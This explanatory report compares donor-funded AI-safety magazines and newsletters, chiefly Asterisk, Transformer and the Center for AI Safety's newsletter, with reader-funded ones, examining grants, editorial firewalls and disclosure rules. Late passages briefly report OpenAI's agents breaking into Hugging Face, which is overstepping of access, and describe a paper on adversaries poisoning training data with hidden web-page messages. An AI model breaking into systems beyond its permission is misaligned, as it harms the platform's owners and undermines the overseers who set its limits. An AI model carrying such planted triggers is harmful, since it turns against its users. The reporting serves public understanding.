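# Donor-funded magazines and newsletters on frontier AI, compared with reader-funded ones

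## What these publications are and who pays for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since about 2022, a small specialist press has developed, made up of magazines, news sites and email newsletters that cover frontier AI almost exclusively or return to it every week. Most of these publications depend either on philanthropic donors, many of whom fear that AI could end in catastrophe, or on readers who pay for a subscription.

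In this field, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, organisations and donors who work mainly on reducing that risk. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. But many AI safety researchers would not call themselves effective altruists, and effective altruists also give to causes such as malaria prevention.

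The biggest donor in the field is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana. It became a separate organisation in June 2017, and the couple are still its main funders.

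The backers of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that funds reporting on AI, give a fair idea of who else pays. Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a directory entry last changed in July 2026, lists eleven. They include Coefficient Giving; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn; and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and also makes grants. The EA (effective altruism) Infrastructure Fund gave in 2023. The rest are mostly smaller funds, family foundations and individuals.

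Anthropic employees may soon join these donors. In March 2026 Transformer, a news site that the Tarbell Center publishes, reported that employees were promising to give away billions, much of which could reach nonprofits close to effective altruism. Anthropic has since gone public. If some of that money goes to the specialist press, a publication could depend on money from shares in a company it covers.

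### Why a specialist press appeared

Writers who started in these years tend to point to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Timothy B. Lee, a technology reporter with a master's degree in computer science, had followed self-driving cars and image recognition for years, but he writes in *About Timothy B. Lee* that none of it surprised him as much as ChatGPT. He launched the newsletter Understanding AI in March 2023. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, was already blogging as a hobby. He made it a weekly commitment soon after the release, according to *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, the page that introduces his newsletter, Interconnects.

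ChatGPT explains the demand, but the business model that lets one person make a living from it is older. Ben Thompson had been writing Stratechery, on the business strategy of technology companies, for about a year when he added a subscription in April 2014. He first planned to show subscribers a different version of the website, but dropped that after two days and sent them a daily email instead. He says on Stratechery that this was the origin of the paid newsletter. Substack later combined the mailing list and the payments in one product that any writer could use, and The Current, a trade publication, reports that it now has millions of paying subscribers. Traditional newsrooms were shrinking in the same years. Lee, who had worked at the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica, told Understanding AI readers in 2026 that all three had laid off staff.

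Asterisk, a quarterly magazine that started in 2022, came from a community that already had ideas and money and was looking for readers. This differs from Lee and Lambert, who began with readers' curiosity and had to find funding. Asterisk's editor, Clara Collier, introduced it on the effective altruism movement's online forum as a magazine of ideas from in and around that movement. She wanted to reach what the magazine's founding post calls the "wider penumbra" of people who care about improving the world but do not follow the forum.

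### Sorting them by money

A donor-funded publication gets most of its income from foundations or wealthy individuals, even if it also sells subscriptions. Transformer is a clear example. Shakeel Hashim started it in 2024 as a mostly one-person weekly and relaunched it in September 2025 with a team of reporters and editors. He wrote in the relaunch post that it aimed to help decision-makers "anticipate and steer" the effects of AI that could reshape society. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money, and Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars advertising and sponsorship.

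Asterisk is harder to classify. Asterisk's *About* lists three sources of income (donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving) but doesn't give their proportions. Judging from outside, one reason to call it donor-funded is that subscriptions seem unlikely to cover its costs. Asterisk's *Print Subscription* page offers four issues for $50, so even 5,000 subscribers, a number chosen only for illustration, would bring in $250,000 a year before the cost of printing and posting 20,000 copies. The remainder would cover only part of the cost of an editor, a managing editor, a publisher, designers and contributors' fees.

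An in-house newsletter comes from an organisation that also does research or advocacy on the newsletter's subject. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, publishes the best-known one, the *AI Safety Newsletter*. According to the newsletter's podcast page, the Center conducts safety research, trains researchers and advocates for safety standards. The newsletter comes out about every two weeks, and the Center says readers need no technical background. Recent issues (*AI Safety Newsletter*, 2026) carry the names of Laura Hiscott, a staff writer, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director.

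A reader-funded publication gets most of its income from paying subscribers. Subscriptions make up the vast majority of Thompson's income, and he explains in *About* that he chose this model so that his incentives would line up with those of his readers. Lee set out to be entirely reader-supported and had no investors or donors. Sebastian Raschka's newsletter, which publishes long technical explanations of language models, is also reader-funded. It passed 200,000 subscribers in 2026, and in *200,000 Subscribers* he credits the paying ones with making his work as an independent researcher possible.

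The label "reader-funded" oversimplifies most of these newsletters, though. Subscriptions cover the expenses of Lambert's Interconnects but don't provide his income. He wrote in Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026) that he had about 900 paying readers in June 2026 and that the newsletter's bank account had hovered around zero for months. In the same post, he disclosed paid advisory roles at two AI companies, Arcee AI and Mercor. He also runs Trillium Labs, a nonprofit that promotes open science at the frontier of AI, and he described the newsletter as "the tip of the spear" of his missions. Interconnects gets its income from readers, as Stratechery does, but its purpose has much in common with that of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, since each writer leads an organisation with a cause and uses the newsletter to advance it.

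Understanding AI's funding has also changed. It took on a reporter whose salary came from a Tarbell fellowship, and Lee began selling advertisements in the summer of 2026 because subscriptions did not bring in enough to pay two people. The newsletter's *Our advertising principles* rules out sponsors that it is likely to write about, such as Anthropic and Nvidia.

The table gives the latest public figures for six publications. Most entries come from the publications' own pages, but Stratechery's price comes from a third party's copy of Thompson (2026), *Apple Price Increases, Apple Intelligence and the E.U*, and Interconnects' price comes from Sidestack's *Interconnects*, an older directory listing that may be out of date. Another directory listing, Reletter's *AI Safety Newsletter*, is the source for that newsletter being free.

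| Publication | Publisher | Began | Main income | Price | Subscribers, free and paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterisk | Obelus, Inc., a nonprofit | 2022 | Donors, including Coefficient Giving, and subscriptions (December 2026) | $50 for four print issues, US only (May 2026) | No public figure |
| Transformer | Tarbell Center | 2024 | Coefficient Giving (October 2026) | No paid tier advertised (April 2026) | Over 11,000 (April 2026) |
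| AI Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety | 2023 | The Center's own budget (2026) | Free (undated listing) | Over 23,000 (May 2026) |
| Stratechery | Thompson, through Stratechery LLC | 2013; paid since 2014 | Subscriptions (2026) | $15 a month or $150 a year (June 2026) | No public figure |
| Interconnects | Nathan Lambert, through Interconnects AI, LLC | Weekly since 2023 | Subscriptions; Lambert earns his living elsewhere (June 2026) | $15 a month or $150 a year (undated listing) | Over 80,000 (August 2026) |
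| Understanding AI | Timothy B. Lee | 2023 | Subscriptions, with advertising since summer 2026 | $79 a year (summer 2026) | Over 390,000 (November 2026) |

The totals in the last column are not a sound basis for comparing the publications, because they count email addresses, and most of those belong to subscribers who pay nothing. About 1.3% of Interconnects subscribers paid in June 2026, and fewer than 1% of Understanding AI subscribers did that summer. The publications also find subscribers in different ways. Nearly half of the readers who answered a survey by Understanding AI (2026) had found it through a recommendation from Substack itself, and its list doubled between March and November. Transformer buys some of its growth. Its April 2026 advertisement for someone to lead its audience work (Transformer, 2026) included running paid LinkedIn campaigns among the duties and gave a target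 of 20,000 subscribers by the end of the year.

One contrast holds despite these caveats. Transformer now lists a team of six, while Lee was running Understanding AI with one colleague and a mailing list many times as long as Transformer's. A donor who cares more about which people read a publication than about how many can pay for a newsroom that its readership would never support.

### Three arrangements that critics run together

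Most arguments about AI safety donors funding journalism concern "donor-funded media" in general. The term covers arrangements that work quite differently, and they are easy to confuse because the Tarbell Center has several roles.

At an independent publication with a donor, the grant pays for most of the operation, but an editor decides what to publish. The safeguard is an editorial firewall, a rule that keeps funders out of decisions about what to publish and how to frame it. Transformer has such a rule on paper. The staff of a donor-funded publication still know that it would shrink or close if the donor left.

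A firewall would make no sense for an advocate's own newsletter. When Hendrycks signs an issue, the publisher and the advocate are the same person, and subscribers signed up partly for the organisation's view of AI. Readers mainly need to know whose newsletter it is, and the publisher's name is on every issue.

A writer with a one-off grant or a fellowship works inside somebody else's publication. The charity listing *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* describes a 12-month programme that places early-career journalists at major newsrooms, as well as smaller grants for single pieces of reporting. The host's editors assign and edit the work, and the host's other income does not depend on the donor. The usual safeguard in these cases is disclosure, which means telling readers, in or beside an article, about a financial tie relevant to its subject. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media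 fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* recorded one such disclosure, in which NBC told readers that Tarbell pays a fellow's salary and that the Future of Life Institute partly funds Tarbell.

That article criticizes fellowships, and Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that fellows and their host newsrooms have complete autonomy from Tarbell. That may well be true of NBC, but it doesn't settle whether Transformer has the same autonomy, because Tarbell is its publisher and its editor, Hashim, sits on Tarbell's leadership team. Likewise, if someone found evidence that Transformer leaned towards its funder's concerns, we would learn very little from it about an NBC reporter whose editors answer to NBC.

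### Selection and influence

Donor-funded publications could write about catastrophic risk far more often than reader-funded ones even if no donor had ever changed a word, because writers choose their funding and funders choose their writers. A count of articles showing such a difference would not be enough to establish that donors' money had changed what anyone wrote.

Suppose a donor-funded writer gives 40% of her articles to catastrophic risk and a reader-funded writer gives it 10%. If the first writer would have given the subject 35% while living on subscriptions, the donor's influence accounts for 5 points of the 30-point gap. The other 25 points are selection, a difference between the writers that existed before the donor funded her. Researchers can find the 40% and the 10% by counting articles, but they can't observe the 35% because the first writer didn't live on subscriptions.

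Selection is probably strong here. Hashim was head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism before he edited Transformer, according to Transformer's account of its staff, though he had also been a journalist at the Economist and Protocol. Asterisk came out of effective altruism, and the same Centre was its first legal host. Kai Williams, who joined Understanding AI as a reporter on a Tarbell fellowship, had already spent time in a training programme for AI safety researchers. Lee announced the hire in Understanding AI's *Welcome Kai!*, where he told readers that Tarbell's funders believe AI poses an existential risk, but that he did not plan to change his coverage or expect existential risk to be a major focus of Williams's reporting. If Williams does write about it more than Lee, the fellowship and the earlier training would explain the difference equally well.

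The same reasoning applies to subscriptions. Thompson chose them because he wanted to answer to readers, and Lee decided against consulting on the side because he wanted to stay independent of the companies he covers. People with those preferences might write differently from Hashim no matter who paid them. Readers also select, because a newsletter that too few people will pay for tends to stop, so the ones left to study are those that found a market. Paying readers can also influence a writer through audience capture, in which the writer's views or emphasis drift towards what those readers want to hear. This is as hard to distinguish from selection as a donor's influence is. If a writer's opinions please her subscribers, she may have shifted towards their views, or they may have subscribed because they already agreed with her.

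Donors can still do harm through their choice of which publications to fund. A donor who never speaks to an editor can change what the public reads by paying for six people to cover AI full time who would otherwise be doing something else. A firewall protects those six from interference once they have the job, but it doesn't affect which publications get grants. Donors could therefore skew the press as a whole without influencing any individual writer's judgement.

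The most useful evidence of how funding affects coverage would come from a writer whose funding changed while everything else stayed the same. Understanding AI comes closest. It kept the same editor as it went from subscriptions alone to having a donor-paid colleague and then to advertising, but AI was changing quickly and the readership was doubling during that time. Comparing Transformer with Stratechery gives much weaker evidence. Transformer's editors say they cover AI on the premise that it could pose large risks to society, while Stratechery's Thompson writes about business strategy, so they would disagree about the week's main story whoever was paying them.

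## How grants pay for Asterisk and Transformer

Much of the money behind Asterisk and Transformer comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's staff choose projects and recommend grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, supplies the money. This is why older grant pages describe Open Philanthropy as having "recommended" a grant, and why Good Ventures also lists Asterisk's 2024 grant. Asterisk's money now goes directly to the magazine's publisher. Transformer's goes through the Tarbell Center, which also pays for fellowships and other grants, so Transformer's costs are much harder to determine.

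### Asterisk's three grants

Asterisk started with a $730,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended to "incubate and launch" a new quarterly journal. Open Philanthropy dates this grant to January 2022 on its page for the magazine's next one. The magazine had no legal entity to receive donations, so the money went to Effective Ventures Foundation USA, the American charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

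This arrangement is called fiscal sponsorship. An existing charity takes in donations for a project, runs its payroll and answers to the tax authorities for how the project spends the money. In Asterisk's founding forum post, Clara Collier wrote that the Centre managed salaries and benefits but that the magazine was independent and kept "full editorial oversight". There is no sign that the Centre ever interfered. Still, a fiscal sponsor is legally responsible for the project's funds and can usually block a payment, and the Centre was a leading organisation in the movement the magazine proposed to write about.

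The second grant, in April 2023, gave the same host $937,231. By the third, in May 2024, the magazine had its own nonprofit, Obelus, Inc. Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* lists that grant as $1,134,769, a figure the funder updated four months after the award. The three grants total $2,802,000, and the second and third were each more than 20% larger than the one before.

Obelus can employ people, sign contracts and accept tax-deductible gifts in its own name. Asterisk therefore no longer needs an effective altruist organisation to run its payroll, and the movement has lost one possible way to put pressure on the magazine. But the large grant still came from the same funder, Open Philanthropy, so Asterisk depends on that funder's opinion of it as much as before.

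The grants also matter far more to the magazine than to the donor. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion over three years to the charities GiveWell recommends. The three Asterisk grants together come to about 0.06% of that.

The magazine's income supports a small staff. Asterisk lists Collier as editor in chief, Angela Chen as managing editor and Nadia Asparouhova as publisher, along with an outside designer and a web developer. They publish four themed print issues a year and a blog called Dagger, hold events, and sell the magazine at bookshops and newsstands across the United States.

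Asterisk received its second grant, in 2023, fifteen months after its first, and its third, in 2024, thirteen months after its second. If it spent the 2023 grant over those thirteen months, it was using about $72,000 of Open Philanthropy's money a month, and at that rate the 2024 grant would have run out in about September 2025. Asterisk still named a Coefficient Giving grant among its sources of income in December 2026, so it has probably had at least one renewal since 2024, although the 2024 grant could have been meant to last longer than the others.

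### Growing a community without recruiting for it

Open Philanthropy said both of the first two grants were part of its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". It listed the 2024 grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, which has a similar aim. Open Philanthropy includes pandemics as well as AI among these risks.

Other grants under that heading suggest what Open Philanthropy wanted from its funding. Lightcone Infrastructure received nearly $3 million over two years, mostly for the online forum LessWrong and exploratory projects. A group in Cambridge received about $35,000 for a biosecurity course and club events. Open Philanthropy did not list journalism as a focus area, and it grouped Asterisk with the forums and courses that bring people into a field and keep them there.

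Collier had told would-be contributors that she was not interested in "movement evangelism", and she ruled out pure philosophy and insider articles about effective altruist organisations. On the face of it, she was declining to do the recruitment that the funder was paying for.

The result Open Philanthropy wanted is mostly compatible with Collier's refusal to run a certain kind of article, because a magazine can attract people to a community by being interesting. Collier expected most pieces to be about the usual effective altruist causes, and she wanted writing on global catastrophic risks for a wider audience. She was open about her sympathies, describing the magazine as against "easy answers, lazy metaphors, and the end of life as we know it". One forum reader, who had never known what to offer people who weren't drawn in by GiveWell's spreadsheets, ordered the first issue for their parents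 and parents-in-law, hoping to introduce them to this way of thinking. A magazine full of appeals to join would probably have been less useful for that.

The aims would conflict if, for example, Asterisk published a long, careful argument that the community greatly overestimates the risk from AI, and it persuaded a few hundred readers to give up plans to work on the problem. Collier had promised to find new ideas, take them seriously and investigate them rigorously, so the article would be a success by her standard. But it would also shrink the community that, according to the grant page, the money was meant to grow. A sensible grantmaker might well prefer a community that hears its critics, but an editor deciding whether to commission the article would have to guess whether this one did.

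Another forum reader asked Collier what sort of reader she hoped to attract and what the magazine might lead that reader to do. Most magazine editors never have to answer the second question, but a funder that wants to grow a community can hardly avoid asking it.

Asterisk has since changed how it presents itself. Open Philanthropy's 2024 page still described it as a journal on effective altruism, among other topics. Its *About* page now calls it the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area, cites essays on local cults and on housing reform in Africa as examples, and does not mention effective altruism. Coefficient Giving has continued to support it, which suggests that the funder doesn't insist on articles about the movement. This is fairly weak evidence that the funder is hands-off, however, because a magazine for the Bay Area reaches many of the engineers and researchers whom a donor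 worried about AI would most want to interest.

### From a residency to a newsroom

Transformer came out of Tarbell, a scheme for training journalists. Cillian Crosson, who had co-founded the nonprofit Training for Good, started Tarbell in 2022. In 2023 Open Philanthropy supported the Tarbell Fellowship through Training for Good. Open Philanthropy said the purpose was to grow and empower the community focused on catastrophic risks, which was word for word the purpose it had given for funding Asterisk, a magazine of ideas.

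Tarbell later added residencies, which give senior writers time and money for in-depth reporting on AI. The 2024 residents included Nathaniel Popper, a former New York Times technology correspondent who later took an editing job at Bloomberg, and Shakeel Hashim. Hashim's residency became a permanent position in which he built up Transformer, according to Tarbell's fundraising page on Manifund, a website for charitable donations.

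Transformer expanded from a newsletter into a newsroom in September 2025. Hashim announced in it that Jasper Jackson, from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, had joined as managing editor and Celia Ford, formerly of Vox and Wired, as a Bay Area reporter. Jamie Condliffe, who had edited at the New York Times and MIT Technology Review, would run a new section for outside opinion. The weekly briefing continued, and subscribers would get one or two other articles by email each week, with the rest on the website.

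Freelancers wrote much of the early work. Jonathan Stein examined whether governments could stop chip smuggling by verifying where chips are, and James Ball, a Pulitzer Prize winner, wrote about AI's effect on the environment. Nikita Ostrovsky explained why a team at Britain's AI Security Institute had criticised researchers' tests for scheming by AI models. Ford first covered the fight over SB 53, a California bill on AI safety. Such reporting takes days or weeks, and Hashim could hardly have done it alone while also writing a weekly briefing.

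Tarbell was asking for more money that same month. On its fundraising page, it gave two main reasons why newsrooms would fail to cover AI properly without help. The first was that journalism is short of money, so editors neglect long investigations and specialist subjects. Many editors with no interest in AI safety would agree with this. The second was "scepticism among journalists" about whether transformative AI could arrive within 20 years or pose risks to society as a whole. Tarbell attributed this scepticism largely to how few journalists had studied the evidence.

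A donor can accept the first reason without holding any view about AI. The second assumes that reporters who learned more would become less sceptical, which may be true. But it means that Tarbell, Transformer's publisher, has told donors what it expects informed journalists to conclude, and it would be awkward for Tarbell if those journalists kept agreeing with the sceptics.

Transformer's funding is renewed less directly than Asterisk's. Coefficient Giving has to keep funding Tarbell, and Tarbell has to keep publishing Transformer. If Tarbell's funding were cut, it could protect the newsroom by making the cuts elsewhere. But it could also decide to move money from Transformer to fellowships.

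### What the $26 million for Tarbell includes

Trace is Manifund's database of AI safety grants, compiled from public sources. It records $25,993,457 in grants to Tarbell between 2022 and 2026, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | Amount recorded | Share | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 88.9% | 5 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8.1% | 3 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2.3% | 1 |
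| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% | 1 |
| Six donors through Manifund | $28,650 | 0.1% | 6 |
| Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman | $10,543 | Under 0.1% | 1 |

The Trace database counts some money it shouldn't and leaves out some donors. It still includes the six gifts through Manifund, which add up to exactly the amount that Tarbell says it returned in September 2026, after Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, a former executive in Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency business who pleaded guilty to fraud. Trace and Civic Tech Guide each list eleven funders, but only four appear on both lists. Trace omits ACX Grants and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, for example.

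These errors hardly affect the main finding. Coefficient Giving's share would fall to 80% only if the seven funders missing from Trace had given about $2.9 million in total, and most of them are individuals or small funds. Funding may even be slightly more concentrated than it looks, since the Washington Examiner reported that the Future of Life Institute has itself received money from Open Philanthropy.

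Transformer gets only part of the $26 million, though. The same money pays for a fellowship programme with stipends of up to $70,000, residencies, grants for single stories and Tarbell's own staff. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reports that Tarbell has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 to a new fund for other newsrooms. The $26 million may also have to cover that pledge, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

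Tarbell asked on its fundraising page for a further $6.4 million for 2026 but did not say how much was for Transformer. At an assumed $150,000 each, including taxes and overheads, Transformer's six staff would cost roughly $900,000 a year before any freelance fees. Transformer would then cost about as much as Asterisk and account for a small part of Tarbell's spending.

Published figures for individual grants also differ, often because they were recorded at different times. Open Philanthropy first put its 2023 fellowship grant at $575,000. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*, which reproduces a later version of the funder's text, gives $999,000 after a change in February 2025. Training for Good received that grant and could spend part of it on its own running costs, so a total for Tarbell could reasonably include all, some or none of it. The Washington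 Examiner, using the ranges Tarbell reports for its donors, put Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund at between $100,000 and $1 million. Trace now has $2.11 million from Tallinn, of which $807,000 came in September 2026.

### The written rules

Transformer's rules on funding are more detailed than Asterisk's, which are one sentence promising full editorial independence and disclosure in stories that mention a funder. Transformer dates its document 8 September 2025, but the text uses the name Coefficient Giving, which Open Philanthropy adopted only later that year, so someone has edited it since without changing the date. This edit is harmless, but a reader who relied on the date could miss a change to a rule.

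Transformer's most important clause bars funders from any part in selecting stories and says they "do not review or influence the content, conclusions, or framing" of the reporting. That goes further than the standard promise in nonprofit news. The Examination's *Policies* promises "a firewall between news coverage decisions and sources of revenue", and Proof News' *Donors* uses almost the same words, which come from the Institute for Nonprofit News, an association of such newsrooms. Transformer's mention of framing is useful because every outlet will cover a new AI model anyway, but a donor who fears catastrophe might care whether the article treats it as a product or as a danger.

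The people who wrote the clause are also the ones who enforce it. Transformer's document provides for no outside body to check whether a funder has seen a draft, and it asks readers to send feedback to Hashim. Asterisk's *About* doesn't provide for one either. Most newspapers also police themselves.

In a separate passage, Transformer is vaguer about Tarbell, its publisher. It says that it keeps its editorial independence and doesn't represent Tarbell's views, but it doesn't repeat the specific ban on choosing or reviewing stories. Such a ban would be hard to write because Hashim edits Transformer and helps lead Tarbell. Asterisk separates the two roles more clearly, at least on paper. It refers people who want to make a major gift to Asparouhova, the publisher, while Collier edits. Hashim is in charge of both Transformer's newsroom and its strategy, so the person who decides whether to run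 a story that could upset the main donor also has reason to worry about Tarbell's finances.

The disclosure clause covers stories in which Transformer reports on its funders or interviews someone who works for them. Read literally, it doesn't cover the hundreds of other organisations that Coefficient Giving funds. For example, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). If Transformer quoted Redwood on that break-in, the clause would not require it to disclose that the two organisations have the same main donor, though it may choose to do so. Asterisk's disclosure rule has the same gap.

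Transformer also discloses reporters' romantic and financial ties but says it will not disclose friendships. Few publications disclose friendships, and a complete list would be absurd. The omission matters more than usual because the AI safety community is small and sociable, so a reporter who covers it well will end up with friends in it.

Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship and says it would never accept payment from a company to write about it. It qualifies the advertising policy with the word "currently", so that could change. The policy protects the newsroom from the influence of AI companies, which have plenty of money and an interest in coverage, but it also rules out the easiest way to depend less on Coefficient Giving.

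Transformer's staff may not own shares in companies it covers, bet on those share prices or hold funds that specialise in AI, but they may hold broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, and nobody may accept gifts worth more than about $50. Freelancers are exempt from the investment ban. They must tell their editor about possible conflicts, and the editor decides whether to tell readers. This is a sizeable exception, because freelancers contributed a lot to the relaunch.

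### What an editorial firewall cannot stop

No firewall covers a donor's choice of whom to fund, and people gave mixed reasons for backing Tarbell. Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation on Manifund because Tarbell's journalists had read the papers, made fewer errors than most reporters and asked critical questions. He said he did not mean that they shared his opinions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, was less sure in his review. He thought Tarbell was pretty unique but doubted whether the field needed more investment, given how much technology reporting already existed.

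Hobbhahn knew the quality of the reporting because the reporters had interviewed him, so a source was recommending money for people who wrote about his field. The sum, $10,000, was trivial, and Tarbell later returned it with the other Manifund donations. But in a community this small, the same people are often sources, readers and donors, and a rule that deals only with funders won't cover all of those relationships.

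Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative nonprofit ProPublica, thinks newsrooms generally should not turn down donors they find objectionable. Tofel (2026) argues in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* that a newsroom with a list of banned donors invites doubts about whether it can cover them fairly, and seems to endorse everyone whose money it takes. By that reasoning, Tarbell made trouble for Transformer when it returned the Manifund donations, since readers could now question any article Transformer published about Manifund. Returning the donations cost Tarbell only about a tenth of 1% of its recorded income, so it is weak evidence of what Tarbell would do if it objected to something Coefficient Giving had done.

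For comparison, Tofel estimates that OpenAI has given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, not counting some significant one-off gifts. That is nearly as much as Trace records for Tarbell from all its donors. Those newsrooms have to cover OpenAI, so its money creates a more direct conflict of interest than Coefficient Giving's does. But OpenAI's money went to many newsrooms with other income, while Transformer has one main donor.

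Hiring can build a donor's outlook into a publication even if the donor never meets a candidate. Someone who thinks Transformer's premise about the risks of AI is nonsense is unlikely to apply for a job there. Tarbell screens its fellows similarly. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* says that the ideal applicant is "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", and that journalism experience is a plus but not required.

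Transformer's hires give only modest support to the idea that it chooses staff for their beliefs. Of the four staff biographies it published around its relaunch, only Hashim's mentions a job at an effective altruist organisation. Jackson and Condliffe spent their careers in the general press. Ford has a doctorate in neuroscience and held a fellowship at Vox's Future Perfect, a section inspired by effective altruism. Rumman Chowdhury, best known for work on bias and accountability in AI systems already in use, wrote the first outside opinion piece with Mala Kumar.

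Journalists from the general press may bring habits that help prevent slanted stories. In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, an employee who came from effective altruism compares that culture with journalism. In this account, effective altruists value openness and moral clarity and will act on rough reasoning when they have nothing better, while journalists value verification and neutrality and see moral clarity as a sign of suspicious ideology. A managing editor with a journalist's habits may do more to stop a slanted story than any clause about funders. But this is one employee's impression, and nobody has tested whether it holds for Transformer's articles.

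Self-censorship before a renewal is the hardest problem to detect. An editor on Asterisk's early schedule was never much more than a year from the next grant decision. If a writer proposed an investigation of Coefficient Giving three months before that decision, the editor could turn it down for good reasons, such as a weak source or a dull subject, and might not know whether the grant had influenced her. The article would go unwritten even though no donor had read anything, called anyone or otherwise breached the firewall.

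There is no public evidence that this has happened at Asterisk or Transformer, but that doesn't tell us much, because rejected pitches rarely become public. Published articles are a better guide. Transformer's March 2026 report on the billions that Anthropic employees had promised to give away shows that it will write about the next generation of AI safety donors. A tough investigation of Coefficient Giving would be stronger evidence of independence. Longer grants would also help editors stay independent, since an editor with three years of funding in hand has less to fear from any one article.

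Reader-funded writers also face renewals, every month or year, but each decision affects much less of their income. Interconnects has 900 or so paying readers, and it loses about 0.1% of its subscription income when one leaves. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Tarbell, Tarbell would lose the source of nearly 90% of its recorded money. Readers can leave in large numbers after an unpopular article, but each decides separately, and some will stay because they liked it.

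Transformer could not easily replace its main donor with subscriptions. At Interconnects, 1.3% of subscribers pay $150 a year. At that rate and price, Transformer's 11,000 subscribers would bring in about $21,000, which would not pay one reporter. The 40,000 subscribers that Tarbell was hoping for in 2025 would bring in only $78,000.

New donors are a more realistic way out, and there may soon be many of them. Stan reported in September 2026 that the next wave of AI safety funding depended on two AI companies listing their shares, and put the amount at stake at $40 billion a year. Anthropic has since listed. With ten large donors, Tarbell would be less vulnerable to a change of mind at Coefficient Giving. But if all ten had made their money at Anthropic, a report that damaged the company could make them all poorer. Transformer's investment rule bars its reporters from owning Anthropic shares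 but doesn't limit how many its donors can own.

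## Newsletters published by AI safety organisations

At Asterisk and Transformer, a donor pays and an editor decides what to print. An in-house newsletter doesn't separate these roles. Donors give to an organisation for its research, training or lobbying, and the organisation spends some of the money on employees who write a newsletter. No editorial firewall stops its director from changing their text. Donors have little reason to interfere, since they have already picked an organisation whose views they like.

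The difference between advocacy and independent editing matters most when a story would hurt the publisher's cause. Suppose a careful study found that an AI failure an organisation had campaigned about for years was much rarer than people thought. An independent editor would ask whether the study was sound and whether readers would care. An advocate would ask the same questions but would also have to consider the campaign. An honest advocate might well run the story anyway, but nobody at the organisation has the job of running it regardless of its effect on the campaign.

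### The AI Safety Newsletter

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) started its newsletter in 2023 and once described it as a weekly. But between 21 July and 24 November 2026, CAIS published ten issues, each exactly two weeks after the last. Alice Blair joined the regular authors, Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, on two of them.

Most issues explain two or three stories at some length, then list other news in a sentence or so each. Each paragraph of the longer stories opens with a bold sentence that gives its main point, so readers can skim. A free audio version lasts about 15 minutes.

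The issue of 1 September 2026 shows how the writers mix news, explanation and their employer's own work. Its first story, about hackers using AI against power and water systems, covered a warning from the US government's cybersecurity agency and a report that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. The writers drew on a think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, to explain that a single American water utility serves too few people to be worth a human hacker's time, but AI makes it practical to attack a great many at once.

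That story ended with a forecast by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure on its own could be "a new superweapon", comparable with nuclear weapons and perhaps easier to get. The writers attributed most of the earlier facts but gave no source for this forecast. It resembles the thinking in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a CAIS paper arguing that countries will threaten to attack each other's most aggressive AI projects. A newcomer would probably not notice the shift from reporting to the organisation's own view.

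The second story covered two reports on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The writers described a quarrel over language between Dwarkesh Patel, who had called the agents a "civilization", and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that AIs experience nothing. They gave both views fairly without choosing between them, and added that the agents' behaviour could pose a severe risk to society whether or not the agents were conscious.

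The issue then listed 21 short items, including one on a court ruling in Anthropic's favour and another on a robot that beat the human sprinting record. Three of the items were articles from AI Frontiers, which CAIS also runs. Hendrycks had co-written one of them, and the item named him without mentioning that he was also an author of the newsletter. The issue did not say that AI Frontiers belonged to CAIS until the very end, in a paragraph advertising the organisation's textbook, course and other projects. By contrast, when an April 2025 issue recommended an article by Corin Katzke, it noted that he was "also an author of this newsletter". The September lapse was minor, since Hendrycks's name was at the top of the issue.

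The Center for AI Safety sometimes gives its own research a full story in its newsletter. In June 2026 it used one to present its paper on "AI betrayal", which argues that adversaries will try to turn AI systems against the people who use them. A rival country might, for example, plant hidden messages in web pages that developers later use as training data. According to the paper, developers can't reliably prevent this, and fear of it could make governments and companies slower to trust AI with high-stakes work.

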